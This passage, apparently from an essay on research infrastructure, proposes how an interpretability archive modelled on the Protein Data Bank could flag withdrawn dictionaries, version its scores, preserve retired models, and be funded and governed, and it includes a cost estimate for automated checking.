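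With those links on file, the archive can automatically add a warning to every graph that depends on a withdrawn dictionary. The warning should give the reason for the withdrawal, because that affects whether the graphs are still usable. If the dictionary was copied from someone else's, the graphs may be sound. If its weights came from the wrong layer, the graphs are probably worthless. If only some feature labels were wrong, the warning should appear only on graphs that contain those features.

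The warning also has to reach people who never visit the website, so the archive should put it in the downloadable file. The PDB's links to reinterpretations don't reach these people. To warn people who downloaded the file before the withdrawal, libraries such as SAELens and circuit-tracer could also check an entry's status whenever someone loads a dictionary, and print a message if the entry is obsolete.

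An archive must also recalculate its scores when it adopts better tests or finds a fault in its software, as the PDB does. *Avoiding pitfalls* describes a software fault that makes the PDB's validation reports misjudge some rings of atoms, including one in the drug sildenafil. The wwPDB had not yet fixed it when the paper was written. An interpretability archive should date every score, name the version of the test, and keep old reports. Otherwise, someone who looks up a score of 0.72 cited in a paper might find a different number and suspect the depositor.

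### Retired models and new kinds of result

Most language models will fall out of use long before researchers stop citing work on them. Neuronpedia still hosts dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019. An archive that holds its own copy of an open model should also keep the software environment needed to run it. It should rerun a few old entries each year to check that they still work.

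Most testing of a closed model ends when the company retires it. The archive should ask for notice and arrange any outstanding audits before then. Afterwards, the entry should state when someone last reproduced the result and that nobody outside the company can repeat it. The entry would still be useful as a record, but later, better tests could not be run on the model, so the entry's scores would gradually become less comparable with those of newer entries.

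New kinds of result will probably cause more work than old models will. In 2026 Neuronpedia featured a tool for browsing attention heads, a "Jacobian lens" from Anthropic, and an "Assistant Axis" for monitoring and stabilising a model's character, as well as the natural language autoencoders described earlier. The number of active features is not a meaningful measure for an autoencoder that produces English sentences, which needs other checks, such as whether the sentences contain invented details.

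Each type with many deposits should have its own small group of experts, including people who did not invent the method. The microscopy archive's trial pages are a good model, because they let researchers use a new score before anyone treats it as a standard. But interpretability researchers can't wait 15 years for settled rules. A group that meets online could publish provisional requirements within a few months and review them every year. Until then, the archive could accept the deposits and mark them "no agreed checks".

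### What automatic checking would cost

Neuronpedia lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, but its home page does not give the size of their grants or the number of staff, so its budget cannot be compared directly with the PDB's. Neuronpedia shows no sign of having anything like the PDB's team of curators. Its *Decode* page, which takes donations for the site and for SAELens, lists a single donor.

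Even a small organisation could afford the computing. The estimate below assumes $2 per processor-hour and ten hours to score each dictionary. That is about five times as long as Karvonen and colleagues needed for a small dictionary, to allow for larger models taking longer to run.

| Task | Assumed amount | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scoring new dictionaries | 1,000 a year | 10,000 | $20,000 |
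| Training random controls for a sample | 50 a year, 36 hours each | 1,800 | $3,600 |
| Checking circuit graphs | 5,000 a year, 5 minutes each | 420 | $840 |
| Re-scoring the archive after a change of tests | 2,000 dictionaries | 20,000 | $40,000 |

This comes to about $24,000 in an ordinary year and $64,000 in a year when the archive re-scores everything. Even the larger sum is less than 1% of what the American PDB centre budgeted for its three main tasks. The volumes are guesses, and a release with hundreds of dictionaries for a very large model could make the bill several times larger. Audits of closed models would cost extra.

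Staff would cost far more than computing. Someone has to maintain the software, answer depositors, read doubtful labels, handle disputes and organise the expert groups. Three people at an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $600,000 a year, about nine times the larger computing bill. Grants for new tools suit this work poorly, because it produces little that is new and has to continue indefinitely. A funder that wants a dependable archive should pay for several years of maintenance at a time.

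The archive would also need a way to settle disputes about its supporters' work and to survive the loss of their funding. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia and has contributed some of its most prominent releases, so Neuronpedia's staff would be in an awkward position if someone challenged one of those releases. A committee with members from several institutions should decide such cases, and the archive should publish the committee's reasons. If the money ran out, another organisation could take over the collection because Neuronpedia's code and data are openly licensed, but it would be safer for a second institution to keep a full, current copy from the start, as the PDB's regional centres do.
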